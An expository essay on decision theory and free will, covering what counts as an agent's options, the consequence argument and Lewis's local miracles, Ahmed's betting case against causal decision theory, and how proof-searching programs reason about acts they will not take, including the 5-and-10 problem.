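Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, asks which propositions should count as an agent's options. He begins with what the agent can do. If you fall out of a helicopter, you will hit the ground whatever you believe or want, but at a junction on a hike, your beliefs and desires affect whether you turn left or right. Roughly, Schwarz says that an agent can do something if some decision would bring it about and she would make that decision given suitably different beliefs and desires. He sets aside the sense of "can" in which determinism implies that we can do only what we actually do.

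The same act has many descriptions, and not all of them are suitable for calculating expected utility. Suppose you find a blueberry bush, but you think there is a 90% chance that its berries are poisonous tutsan berries and a 10% chance that they are blueberries. Because they are in fact blueberries, you can make "I eat a blueberry" true. Eating a blueberry is worth 1 to you, eating a tutsan berry −100, and eating nothing 0. Given that you eat a blueberry, you are certain not to poison yourself, so "I eat a blueberry" scores 1 and beats eating nothing. "I eat a berry from this bush" scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89.9, which correctly accounts for the risk.

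An option's description should not reveal anything the agent is unsure of. It must also distinguish the option from the others. "I eat something" fails the second requirement because it doesn't specify whether you eat a berry or a cracker from your bag.

These two requirements often conflict. Schwarz takes an example from Jeffrey, in which an experienced marksman aims at a distant target. The marksman controls his posture so finely that he is in effect choosing among thousands of configurations of his joints. We could tell these apart by their exact angles and forces, but he doesn't know those. He knows he is aiming at the target, but that description fits thousands of configurations.

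Even "I raise my arms" is too informative to count as an option, because it implies that my arms work. If I would hate to be paralysed, this proposition may score better than "I don't raise my arms" simply because it rules out paralysis, even though my wish not to be paralysed gives me no reason to raise my arms.

### Decisions, outward acts and tryings

Some philosophers conclude that options are inner events, such as deciding or trying to raise an arm, rather than outward acts, such as raising it. Hedden (2012), in *Options and the subjective ought*, argues that an agent's options are the decisions she is able to make. He thinks that an agent must be able to take each of her options, that she must believe that she can, and that her options must depend only on her beliefs and desires.

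In Hedden's main example, which Schwarz quotes on his blog, a hiker called Jane comes to a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and doing so has higher expected utility than heading upstream or turning back. But the water is fast and reaches mid-thigh, and she seriously doubts that she can get across. Hedden concludes that she ought not to ford the creek. If he is right, being able to do something is not enough to make it an option. Hedden presents this as an objection to Jeffrey and Lewis, but Schwarz replies that neither held the view Hedden refutes. Lewis counted as options only what an agent can make true "at will", although he did not explain that phrase.

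A harder case is an agent who believes her options are A and B when they are really A and C, where B and C both have higher expected utility than A. Suppose a hiker thinks she can turn back (A) or cross by a bridge downstream (B). Unknown to her, a flood has swept the bridge away, but she could wade across where she stands (C). Schwarz observes that a theory of what is rational given an agent's beliefs should not recommend C, because she is unaware of it, or B, because it is not in her power.

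If the hiker's options are the outward acts she is able to perform, she ought to wade across, even though she thinks she can't. We could add that she must also believe she is able to perform them, but then turning back would be her only option, and she would count as irrational for setting off towards a bridge that she has every reason to expect is there. If her options are decisions, she can and ought to decide to cross by the bridge. She won't get across, but not because she chose badly. The result is much the same if her options are tryings, since she can try to reach the bridge and cross it.

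But decisions are not entirely under an agent's control either. Schwarz imagines a demon who monitors your brain and will strike you down as soon as he detects that you are about to decide to turn left. You can't decide to turn left, even though your beliefs and desires are the same as they would be without the demon. So the decisions you can make depend on facts outside your mind that you may know nothing about.

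Critics of Hedden have turned cases like this into a general argument. For any decision you are able to make, there could be a person with exactly your beliefs and desires whom a demon prevents from making it. She is not able to make that decision, so it is not one of her options. If beliefs and desires alone settle what a person's options are, it is not one of yours either. Since this holds for any decision, nobody would ever have any options. The critics keep the requirement that agents can take their options and conclude that options depend partly on the outside world. This removes one objection to counting outward acts as options but leaves the problem that agents are often unsure which outward acts they can perform.

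Hedden responds that decision theory does not apply to agents whom demons prevent from deciding. Schwarz is inclined to agree, but he thinks the mere possibility of such agents shows that Hedden is wrong about what their options depend on. He also doubts that treating decisions as options solves the marksman's problem, because "I decide to aim at the target" still fits thousands of things the marksman might do.

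Schwarz bases his proposal on the example of a robot that sends commands to its motors. One command usually moves it to the left, but may fail if the floor is slippery or a glass wall is in the way. Jeffrey had suggested that an option can be a gamble, such as moving left with probability 0.8 and staying in place with probability 0.2. But the robot has to get these probabilities from somewhere, and revise them if it learns that the floor is wet. Schwarz gives each command its own label, so the robot can tell its options apart. The label does not describe the command or its effects, so choosing it doesn't rule out any possibility about the outside world. The robot learns from experience how likely each movement is given each label.

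Schwarz thinks we should model human choice in the same way, with a label for each of the internal states that control our behaviour. The hiker would have a label for the state that sends her towards the bridge, and she would have beliefs about how likely she is to get across if she chooses it. The main drawback is that his theory applies only to agents who have full control over these internal states. If the demon is watching, you still have a label for turning left, but you can't choose it.

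### Can an agent follow a policy if it can take every step?

Following a policy may require several acts at different times. In an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, an editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person to review it, and he has the time. The best result would be for him to accept and write the review. If he declines, somebody else will write an adequate one. The worst result would be for him to accept and not write it. This is what would happen if he accepted, because he would keep putting the review off, although nothing would prevent him from writing it.

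Jackson and Pargetter defend *actualism*, the view that we should judge an act by what the agent would actually do afterwards. They conclude that the professor ought not to accept. But they also say that he ought to accept and write, because that is the best combination of acts open to him.

*Possibilists* hold instead that he ought to do whatever belongs to the best course of action he could follow over time, so he ought to accept. He can accept now and will be able to write the review later. That he would choose not to write it doesn't show that he can't. Possibilists object that actualism lets him use his own laziness to escape an obligation. An actualist can reply that if he accepts, the editor will get no review.

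Part of the disagreement is about what the professor can do *now*. Suppose he would procrastinate no matter what he resolved today. On Schwarz's definition of "can", he can accept today, because a decision he could make today would bring that about. Likewise, he will be able to write next week, because a decision he could make then would lead him to write. But no decision he could make today would bring about both, so he cannot now ensure that he accepts and writes.

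*What Are Our Options?* proposes that an agent's options at a given time are the actions "scrupulously securable" by her at that time. Roughly, these are the actions she would perform if she formed a suitable intention that she is then able to form. If a firm resolution today would get the professor to write, accepting and writing is one of his options, and he ought to do it. Otherwise it is not an option, and he ought to decline.

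Parfit's hitchhiker is in a similar position. He would be physically able to hand over the money in town. But he never does what he believes will be worse for him, so no resolution he could form in the desert would lead him to pay. A possibilist can say that he could follow the policy "accept the ride and pay". But the policy is not an option for him if his options are only what he can secure by forming an intention in the desert.

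Everitt and colleagues describe a related failure, which they call time inconsistency. An agent plans how to act if it makes a certain observation, but changes its mind and does something else once it makes that observation. They treat this as bad planning because the agent has wrongly predicted its own acts. By that standard, a professor who accepts because he plans to write the review has planned badly.

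### Situations the agent cannot tell apart

Some policies are unavailable because of what the agent doesn't know. In the model that Everitt and colleagues use, a policy depends only on the agent's history, meaning its past acts and observations. The environment may have a hidden state that the agent never observes directly. A policy therefore prescribes the same act in any two situations with the same history, even if their hidden states differ.

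Logicians make a similar restriction in *logics of strategic ability*, which are formal languages for stating what an agent or a group can guarantee. They consider only *uniform* strategies, which prescribe the same act in all situations that the agent cannot tell apart. Without this restriction, they would credit agents with abilities that nobody has. Schwarz describes a choice between two berries, where you know that one is a blueberry and the other a poisonous tutsan berry, but not which is which. If the blueberry is on the left, you can get it by taking the left berry, and if it is on the right, you can get it by taking the right one. But you can't tell these situations apart, and no single act gets you the blueberry in both, so no uniform strategy guarantees that you get it.

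The policy "take the left berry if it is the blueberry, otherwise take the right one" would succeed every time, but it is not uniform. If we counted it as available, we would have to say that you can guarantee yourself a blueberry. Schwarz excludes "I eat the blueberry" from your options for a similar reason. You could not rationally become certain that you will eat it merely by deciding what to do.

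Uniformity also excludes some of the umbrella acts. Of the 16 functions from states to outcomes, the four without contradictions correspond to always taking the umbrella, always leaving it, taking it only if it will rain, and taking it only if it won't. If the walker has no information about the weather, only the first two are uniform. In Garrabrant's terms, whether it will rain is not observable for her. All four policies become available if she hears a perfectly reliable forecast before she goes out, but only the first two remain available if she then forgets it.

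A policy that isn't uniform need not be contradictory. A walker who guesses may happen to take her umbrella on every wet day and leave it at home on every dry one. A fact can also influence what an agent does even if she doesn't know that fact. Everitt and colleagues discuss a parasite that attracts its hosts to cats, so infected people are more likely to pet a kitten. If the influence were strong enough, "pet the kitten if infected, and otherwise don't" would describe what a certain person does. But if she can't tell whether she is infected, she can't choose between this rule and its opposite, whichever has the higher expected utility.

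## Could a deterministic agent have chosen otherwise?

Schwarz sets aside the threat from determinism in his account of options. Peter van Inwagen argues that if determinism is true, nobody has a choice about anything. If he is right, no agent in a deterministic world could have followed a policy other than the one it chose.

### The consequence argument

Van Inwagen's *consequence argument* starts from the idea that, if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and the remote past. We have no say over the laws or over what happened before we were born, so we seem to have no say over what follows from them. The formal version uses two rules, which van Inwagen calls Alpha and Beta.

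- Alpha: if p is logically necessary, nobody has a choice about p.
- Beta: if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about "if p then q", then nobody has a choice about q.

Let P₀ be a complete description of the world at some time before anyone had a choice about anything. Sider, in *Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument*, suggests the time of the dinosaurs. Let L state all the laws of nature, and let P be any truth, such as "Anna takes both boxes". *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* and *How to Make Beta Better* present the standard version of the consequence argument in seven steps.

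1. Necessarily, if P₀ and L are true, P is true. (Determinism implies this.)
2. Necessarily, if P₀ is true, then "if L, then P" is true. (This restates step 1.)
3. Nobody has a choice about "if P₀, then if L, then P". (From step 2, by Alpha.)
4. Nobody has a choice about P₀. (Premise: the past is fixed.)
5. Nobody has a choice about "if L, then P". (From steps 3 and 4, by Beta.)
6. Nobody has a choice about L. (Premise: the laws are fixed.)
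7. Nobody has a choice about P. (From steps 5 and 6, by Beta.)

Philosophers who conclude that determinism rules out free choice are called *incompatibilists*, and their opponents are *compatibilists*.

In 1996, Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to this reasoning, which Gallow (2021) retells in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*. You have a coin that you could flip, but you don't. The coin does not land heads, and you have no choice about that, because no choice of yours would have made it land heads. For the same reason, you have no choice about its not landing tails. Alpha and Beta imply that you therefore have no choice about its landing neither way. But you do have a choice about that, since flipping the coin would have made it land one way or the other. Alpha is hard to doubt, so Beta seems to be wrong.

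Van Inwagen revised his definition in response. In the version that Sider quotes, a truth is unalterable only if nothing that anyone has ever been able to do "might have the consequence that it was false". Flipping the coin might have made it land heads, so the truth that it didn't land heads no longer counts as unalterable. The counterexample therefore fails, and a compatibilist needs another objection.

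### Breaking a law

David Lewis addresses this question in "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981). Suppose the past and the laws of nature determine that my hand stays on the desk. If I had raised it, either the past would have been different or something would have violated a law. Lewis accepts that something would have violated a law, but distinguishes two abilities I might have.

- I was able to do something such that, if I had done it, a law would have been broken.
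- I was able to break a law, by doing something that would itself have violated a law or caused a violation.

Lewis thinks a compatibilist only has to say that I have the weaker ability. If I had raised my hand, a law would have been broken just before I acted. Perhaps a neuron that did not in fact fire would have fired, and everything afterwards would have followed the laws. Raising my hand would not have broken the law or caused it to be broken. By contrast, somebody who threw a stone faster than light would break a law by throwing it, and nobody is able to do that.

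Lewis puts the violation there because of how he compares possible worlds. Rennick and McDonnell (2025), in *Backwards counterfactuals*, list his four priorities from 1979. In order of importance, the first three are to avoid large, widespread violations of law, to make the region that exactly matches the actual world as big as possible, and to avoid small, local violations. Approximate similarity comes last and counts for little or nothing. A world with one stray neuron matches ours for billions of years, so it is closer than a lawful world whose whole past is slightly different. Philosophers call the stray event a *miracle*, meaning only that it violates the laws of the actual world.

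Šuster explains in *Arguing about Free Will* how Lewis's distinction affects the consequence argument. If having a choice about something requires only the weaker ability, we do have a choice about the laws, so step 6 is false. If it requires the stronger ability, the premises about the past and the laws are true, but we can still act otherwise, so Beta is invalid.

Van Inwagen replied that a free agent in a deterministic world would have to be able to perform miracles. Beebee's *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited* defends Lewis against this charge but raises a similar one. For Lewis, the laws are the regularities that best combine simplicity and strength in describing what actually happens. Beebee argues that, on this view, he cannot rule out that we are able to perform miracles. She proposes to repair the account with a broadly conditional analysis of ability, which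 incompatibilists tend to reject. This analysis would also have to deal with Austin's golfer and with the man who cannot bring himself to take a red candy.

### Four plausible claims

Lewis's miracles are one solution to a puzzle that Gallow adapts from Cian Dorr. Suppose the laws are deterministic, nothing ever violates them, and you drive along the coast road instead of the motorway. These four claims all seem true.

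- *No miracle*: if you had taken the motorway, nothing would have violated the laws of nature.
- *Same beginning*: if you had taken the motorway, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
- *Difference*: if you had taken the motorway, some actual truth would have been false.
- *Combination*: if two things would have been true on some supposition, then anything they jointly necessitate would have been true too.

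But the initial conditions and the absence of miracles together guarantee that you take the coast road. So *No miracle*, *Same beginning* and *Combination* imply that if you had taken the motorway, you would have taken the coast road. The same reasoning applies to every other truth, so nothing would have been different, which contradicts *Difference*.

| Claim given up | By whom | What would have happened on the motorway |
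|---|---|---|
| *No miracle* | Lewis | a small miracle shortly before you chose |
| *Same beginning* | Dorr | a slightly different universe from the start |
| *Difference* | perhaps some incompatibilists | nothing different |
| *Combination* | Gallow | no miracle, and the same initial conditions |

Giving up *Difference* has the worst consequences. Nothing would depend on anybody's choice, and Gallow adds that we would lose the many scientific explanations of how one thing depends on another. Lewis accepts that the truth of physics depends on your choice of road, and Dorr accepts that the first moments of the universe do. Both views seem odd, but less so than giving up *Difference*.

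Gallow keeps both of those judgments by limiting what we may change when we imagine another choice. Suppose you stand on a roof with no safety net below. I say that if you jumped, you would die. You answer that you have no death wish, so if you jumped, there would be a net. My conditional holds fixed the absence of a net, while yours holds fixed your wish to live. Gallow thinks a causal theory of choice should use only conditionals like mine, which hold fixed whatever the act does not influence. Your choice of road influences neither the laws nor the initial conditions, so both stay fixed.

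*Combination* fails on this account because of how Gallow evaluates conditionals. He represents facts as variables and requires that each can be set independently of the others. We can do this with your choice and whether there is a miracle, or with your choice and the initial conditions, but not with all three, since fixing the initial conditions and the absence of miracles also fixes your choice. So on this account there is no answer to whether, if you had taken the motorway, there would have been *either* a miracle *or* a different beginning. Many people will think the answer is obviously yes, and Gallow accepts that it is yes in ordinary English. He denies only that we can use the ordinary conditional to work out what you control.

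### Suzie's bet

An agent who follows causal decision theory can lose money depending on which of these views it accepts. In *Causal Decision Theory is False*, Ahmed (2010) imagines Suzie, a determinist who has to choose between two bets on a proposition P. She raises her hand to accept Bet 1 and lowers it to accept Bet 2. P is true if and only if the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she now lowers her hand.

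| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | win $1 | lose $10 |

Suzie cannot affect what happened in 10 million BC, so the causal decision theorist uses the same probability, p, for P when evaluating either bet. With dollars as utilities, Bet 1 is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Bet 1 is worth $9 more whatever p is, so causal decision theory recommends it.

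But Suzie can work out in advance how each bet will end. If she raises her hand, nothing determined her to lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. Causal decision theory therefore recommends a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win. Evidential decision theory recommends Bet 2, since taking it is conclusive evidence that P is true.

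The calculation for Bet 1 includes a chance of winning $10, even though Suzie is certain she won't win it. If P is true, she will lower her hand. On Lewis's account, if she had raised it instead, a miracle would have occurred long after 10 million BC, so the ancient state of the world would have been the same. P would still have been true, and she would have won. Ahmed argues that Bet 1 is therefore equivalent to a bet that the laws of nature will be broken.

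The bets have the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where many causal decision theorists are content to take both boxes. Ahmed answers that everyone he has tried the example on in philosophy seminars and pubs, including causal decision theorists, prefers Bet 2. He also thinks a supernatural predictor is easier to dismiss than determinism, which many sensible people believe.

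The difficulty remains even if we deny determinism. Ahmed describes probabilistic laws under which one bet gives a 20% chance of winning $3 and an 80% chance of losing $1, for an average loss of 20 cents. A second bet gives an 80% chance of winning $1 and a 20% chance of losing $3, for an average gain of 20 cents. Causal decision theory recommends the first bet because it pays $2 more than the second, whatever the past was like.

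Gallow adapts Ahmed's cases to show that Lewis's and Dorr's views each have trouble with a different bet. In the case for Lewis, you are certain that there are no miracles. A safe bet pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one, while a long shot pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. If you take the safe bet, Lewis's view implies that you would have won $11 with the long shot, because there would then have been a miracle. If you take the long shot, you win $1, but you would have won nothing with the safe bet. Lewis's view therefore favors the long shot either way, although people who take it win $1 and people who take the safe bet win $10. The same problem arises for Dorr's view if the bets are about the initial conditions.

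| What would have been different | Bets on a miracle | Bets on the initial conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The laws (Lewis) | long shot | safe bet |
| The initial conditions (Dorr) | safe bet | long shot |
| Neither (Gallow) | safe bet | safe bet |

Gallow's account gives the sensible answer in both cases. It gives no answer if the bets are on the proposition that there are no miracles *and* the initial conditions were as you believe. Gallow is unsure what the right answer would be, because he is unsure whether that combination is outside your control. His account also doesn't seem to help Suzie, because if the distant past would have been the same whatever she did, the argument that Bet 1 is always $9 better still works.

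### Does Suzie face a decision?

One reply is that Suzie has nothing to decide. Jordan Howard Sobel argued in 1988 that an agent facing an infallible predictor cannot consistently think that both acts are open. Sandgren and Williamson object in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020) that, by the same reasoning, anyone convinced of determinism never has anything to decide, because such a person believes that only one act is compatible with the past and the laws.

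James Joyce's 2016 version avoids that result. In it, whether someone faces a real choice depends on how we describe the problem. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can list the possible states as "rain" and "no rain". Neither state implies what she will do, so she faces a real choice. Suzie can't use such a list, because her winnings depend on whether the past determined her act. Each state she has to consider implies a single act. Joyce concludes that she is trying to find out what she will do rather than deciding what to do.

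Sandgren and Williamson doubt that caring about a deterministic hypothesis could turn a choice into a discovery. They also describe a case between the umbrella and Suzie's bets, with three acts and three hypotheses about the past. Each hypothesis rules out one act. The crossed-out payoffs could come about only if the laws were violated.

| | Past rules out A | Past rules out B | Past rules out C |
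|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | ~~100~~ | 0 | 0 |
| Act B | 10 | ~~0~~ | 10 |
| Act C | 10 | 10 | ~~0~~ |

Every column leaves two acts open, so even Joyce should count this as a decision. Act A is plainly a bad choice, since nobody can lawfully get its only good payoff. But ordinary causal decision theory recommends A to an agent who is confident enough that the past rules A out. In Joyce's more elaborate 2012 theory, the agent revises her probabilities as she deliberates. Sandgren and Williamson calculate that an agent who starts out thinking the three hypotheses equally likely ends up with a probability of 17/19 that she will choose A.

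Their own theory, Selective Causal Decision Theory, ignores the crossed-out payoffs. For each act, the agent removes the states in which that act would require a violation of the laws, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates expected utility as a causal decision theorist would. Act A is then worth 0, while B and C are worth 10 each. In Suzie's case, the only remaining payoffs are a $1 loss for Bet 1 and a $1 win for Bet 2, so she should take Bet 2. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor is very reliable but not perfect, no payoff requires a violation, and the theory still recommends taking both boxes.

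Sandgren and Williamson keep both bets among Suzie's options. They accept that she may be able to raise her hand even if the past determines that she won't, and they exclude only the combination of raising it and P's being true. The most reasonable lesson to draw from Ahmed's case seems to be that even if an agent could have followed a policy she didn't choose, we needn't count every payoff she would have received from it in its favour.

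The theory is less clear about agents who are not quite certain. Suppose Suzie is 99% sure that P determines which bet she takes. If she may ignore a payoff only when she is *certain* that it requires a violation, she should now take Bet 1, so a tiny doubt reverses the advice. If high confidence is enough, the theory needs a threshold, and any threshold looks arbitrary. Sandgren and Williamson leave the matter open.

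*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, by the same two philosophers, attributes the problem to the usual way of evaluating conditionals, on which the laws would have been different if you had acted otherwise. It suggests either adding impossible worlds, where you act otherwise and the laws still hold, or describing the bets so that they refer to the actual laws whichever world we consider.

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga argues that no theory in a wide class can both give the intuitive answer about a bet on the laws of nature and recommend taking two boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem whose payoffs depend on those same laws. If he is right, a causal decision theorist who wants to avoid the losing bet must either give up two-boxing in at least one case or look for a theory outside that class.

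It also matters why the agent would have made the other choice. In the blog post *Why would you do that?*, Schwarz considers someone who stays away from a cliff edge because she is afraid of heights. If we suppose she went to the edge because she wasn't afraid, going may look attractive, but this treats her fear as something she could choose not to have. If we suppose she went despite her fear, because of some glitch in her brain, she would probably turn round at once and see a doctor. She isn't asking about either case when she wonders whether to go.

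### The deliberator's own "could"

Another approach starts from what the agent believes while she is choosing. Suzie doesn't know whether the past determined her to raise her hand or to lower it. Perhaps both acts are open to her simply because she can't yet rule either out.

Isaac Levi holds that a person's beliefs limit his options. In his example, Sam is certain that he won't hand over his wallet, so handing it over is not possible "as far as he is concerned". Levi also writes that "deliberation crowds out prediction", and he means more than that we can't deliberate once we are certain. He thinks that an agent who gives her own acts probabilities at all must give each of them either 0 or 1. So while she is still deciding, she cannot even think that she will probably take an umbrella.

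Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, accepts the claim about certainty but adds a qualification. If I am sure that I will mow the lawn because I have just decided to, my certainty comes from deliberation and doesn't threaten it. The trouble arises when I am certain for some other reason, such as a brain scan or an oracle's announcement. From this, Baker argues that no agent could be both perfectly rational and omniscient:

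1. An agent who is certain of what she will do, on grounds other than her own deliberation, cannot rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
2. A perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about some act.
3. An omniscient agent is certain, on such grounds, of everything she will do.

Baker argues against the theory, held by Michael Smith and others, that you have most reason to do whatever a perfectly rational and omniscient version of you would do or advise. If Baker is right, no such version of you could exist.

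David Hunt objected that an earlier argument of this kind confuses what will happen with what must happen. I can believe that I will stay at home without believing that I have no alternative. Baker replies that an omniscient agent who will stay at home is certain that she will, can't abandon that certainty by an act of will, and can't rationally decide to do what she is certain she won't do. So as long as the agent remains perfectly rational, she can't decide to go out. This reply depends on her perfect rationality and on a certainty that no evidence could change, so it doesn't show that an ordinary person who is fairly sure of staying at home is unable to go out.

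Joyce and Alan Hájek, in Hájek's case in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, reject Levi's stronger claim that a deliberating agent can't assign probabilities to her own acts. One argument for Levi's claim appeals to betting. If you offer me a bet that pays $50 if I go to a party, you give me a new reason to go, so my interest in the bet doesn't reveal how likely I thought I was to go before you offered it. Joyce answers that this is a defect in using bets to measure belief, and doesn't show that I had no belief to measure. He also argues that our beliefs about what we will decide help to cause our decisions. This seems right, at least for people. Someone who usually orders the soup can think she will probably order it again while she is still reading the menu.

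Causal decision theory does not always require such predictions either. Bet 1 was $9 better than Bet 2 for every value of p, so Suzie could work this out without any view about what she would do.

An option isn't available to an agent just because she is uncertain what she will choose. A hiker heading for a washed-out bridge doesn't know whether she will cross it. Her uncertainty explains why she deliberates, but she can't cross because the bridge is gone.

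It isn't clear that uncertainty is necessary either. If an oracle convinces Suzie that she will lower her hand, further deliberation may be pointless, but she is still physically able to keep it raised. If uncertainty were necessary, people would lose abilities whenever someone convinced them of a prediction about what they will do. That is even harder to accept if they then try to prove the prediction wrong. An agent that knew its own source code might never be uncertain about what it will do. Kocurek raises this possibility for artificial agents in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, but thinks it is rare among humans.

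A better reason to count raising a hand as one of Suzie's options is that she would raise it if she decided to, and nothing like a phobia or a demon prevents her from deciding to. Both can be true even if the state of the world in 10 million BC implied that she would lower it.

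## How can an agent consider a choice that its own program rules out?

We can describe a coherent world in which Suzie raises her hand because one neuron fires differently or the past was slightly different. It is harder to do this for a program, because once we fix its code and input, the claim that it returns something else is mathematically false. Yet a program that chooses by comparing its options has to work out what would follow from such false claims.

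### "Could" as a list of candidates

A route planner calculates that three roads take 40, 55 and 70 minutes, and returns the fastest. Given the same map, it always returns the same road, but it calculates a time for all three before it does. On one reading, "the planner could return the 70-minute road" means only that this road is among the candidates it examines. That is compatible with the planner always returning the 40-minute road, because it can calculate a time for a road without returning it.

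*Decision theory: Why Pearl helps reduce "could" and "would"* (Salamon, 2009) combines this reading with a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl represents the world as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. In Salamon's example, the season affects whether a beach is sunny, and the number of visitors depends on the sunshine and the day of the week. To find out how many people would have visited if last Wednesday had been sunny, we set the sunshine variable to "sunny", ignore the season's influence on it, leave the day as Wednesday, and recalculate the number of visitors.

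For an agent, each "could" is then a possible setting of one variable, and each "would" is the result of the recalculation. But Pearl's method doesn't determine which variable represents the agent's choice. Salamon describes three candidates.

| Variable the agent sets | What "I could take one box" means | Choice in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| its action | "one box" is a possible action | two boxes |
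| its physical circuitry | some possible circuitry takes one box | one box |
| the output of its algorithm | "one box" is a possible output | one box |

If the agent imagines changing only its action, the prediction stays the same, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. If it imagines changing its circuitry, which the predictor has examined, the prediction changes too.

In some versions of the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, an agent that sets its own circuitry chooses differently from one that sets its algorithm's output. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the other player runs the same algorithm but has never examined our agent. An agent that sets its own circuitry will defect, because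 its circuitry has no effect on the other player. An agent that sets the algorithm's output will cooperate, because that output determines both players' choices.

Treating "could" as a list of candidates explains how a deterministic program can deliberate. But the list may include an unavailable act, such as crossing the hiker's washed-out bridge, or omit an available one. This reading also makes "could" depend on how a program works internally. One chess program might compare thousands of moves, while another looks up its move in a table. Even if they always play the same moves, only the first has alternatives on this reading.

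We also still need to work out what would happen if the agent chose each candidate. Pearl's method can do this only after somebody has drawn the network, which Soares and Fallenstein point out is not straightforward. An accurate model of the world would represent the agent as a collection of transistors or neurons, with no single variable for its action. Deciding what counts as "the agent's action" is harder still if the agent runs on several machines at once.

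### An agent that searches for proofs

*What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong by a user called cousin_it, describes an agent that finds the "woulds" for itself. The agent and its world are both deterministic programs, and the agent can read the code of both. We can write Newcomb's problem like this, where agent() returns 1 for taking only box B and 2 for taking both boxes:

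```
def world():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box_b + (box_a if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The first line inside the program puts $1,000 in box A. The next line fills box B unless the agent returns 2, so this call to agent() represents the prediction. The last line adds up the winnings, which are the contents of B plus the contents of A if the agent returns 2, so this call represents the choice. Since agent() returns the same value both times, the predictor is perfect.

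The agent works in three steps:

1. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U".
2. Of the statements it has proved, it picks the one with the largest U.
3. It returns the A in that statement.

Two of these statements are easy to prove. If agent() returns 2, then box B is empty and world() returns 0 + 1,000 = 1,000. If agent() returns 1, then box B is full and world() returns 1,000,000 + 0 = 1,000,000. Neither proof requires looking at the agent's code. The agent picks the larger payoff and returns 1.

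A simpler agent could replace every call to agent() with 1, then with 2, and compare the results. An agent that searches for proofs can do slightly more. If the predictor runs a differently written program, this agent can still get the right answer by proving that the other program returns the same value as its own.

In elementary logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" clause is false. Since the agent returns 1, the statement "if agent() returns 2, then world() returns 1,000" is true, but so is "if agent() returns 2, then world() returns 5,000,000". If the agent proved the second statement, it would take both boxes in the hope of winning five million.

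But it can't prove that statement if its axioms are consistent. Suppose it did, and found no larger payoff. It would return 2, which would make the "if" clause true, so world() would have to return 5,000,000. But world() returns 1,000 whenever agent() returns 2, so the axioms would have led to a false result about a simple calculation. They could also prove the correct result, so they would be inconsistent. The agent can safely rely on the statement it acts on, because acting on it makes the statement's "if" clause true.

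To reason "I have found a million for returning 1, so I will return 1, so I can't return 2", the agent would have to prove that the rest of its search won't turn up anything better. Our argument that it won't assumed that the axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Anyone else can run the program and see that it returns 1, but a proof that writes out the whole run, including every proof the agent examines, would be much longer than the agent's limit.

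The agent therefore treats both acts as possible even though it has complete information about its own code. This does not show what would have happened if it had returned 2. A commenter on the post says that the agent's success confirms only the statement about the act it performs. The statement about the other act has no clear meaning beyond the fact that the search found a proof of it.

### The 5-and-10 problem

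An agent can choose badly even if it relies only on true statements. The same commenter imagines a world that pays 1,000 if the agent returns 1, and 5 if it returns 2. Suppose an adviser tells the agent, "If you return 1, you will get 1. If you return 2, you will get 5." The agent returns 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than it would have got by returning 1. Both of the adviser's statements are then true, the first only because the agent didn't return 1.

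A proof search can mislead an agent in the same way. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10. It has a list of possible comparisons between the two acts, looks for a proof of each in turn, and acts on the first one it proves. The first comparison on its list happens to be this one, which we can call S:

"If I take the 5, I get $5, and if I take the 10, I get nothing."

By *Löb's theorem*, if a system of axioms proves "if S is provable, then S is true", then the system also proves S. We can apply this theorem to our agent if its search is long enough.

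1. Suppose S is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5, because $5 is better than nothing.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true automatically.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's axioms can prove this, because steps 1 and 2 use only the code of the agent and its world.
4. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the 5. It has made no logical error. The proof led it to take the 5, and taking the 5 made S true.

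The agent in cousin_it's post avoids this trap because it keeps searching after the first comparison it can prove. It also proves that taking the 10 yields $10, and it acts on the largest payoff it has found. Soares and Fallenstein avoid the trap by ordering the search. Their algorithm starts with the best outcome and checks, for each act, whether it can prove that the act leads to that outcome. If it finds a proof, it performs that act. If it finds none for any act, it moves on to the next-best outcome.

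Suppose this algorithm could prove that it won't perform some act. It could then prove that the act leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from the false supposition that it performs the act. So it would either perform that act, which would contradict the proof, or perform another act that it has also proved to lead to the best outcome. In the second case it does get the best outcome.

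This protection works only when the algorithm is reasoning about itself. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, it advises a program that always returns "Low", where "High", "Med" and "Low" are worth 3, 2 and 1. One can easily prove that this program does not return "Med", and therefore that "if it returns 'Med', the outcome is 3". If the algorithm considers "Med" before "High", it recommends "Med". The method also finds the best act only if there is a proof of what that act leads to, so it is poorly suited to worlds that involve chance. And it requires an oracle that can determine whether a proof exists, which no computer could do in general. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not to build a practical program.

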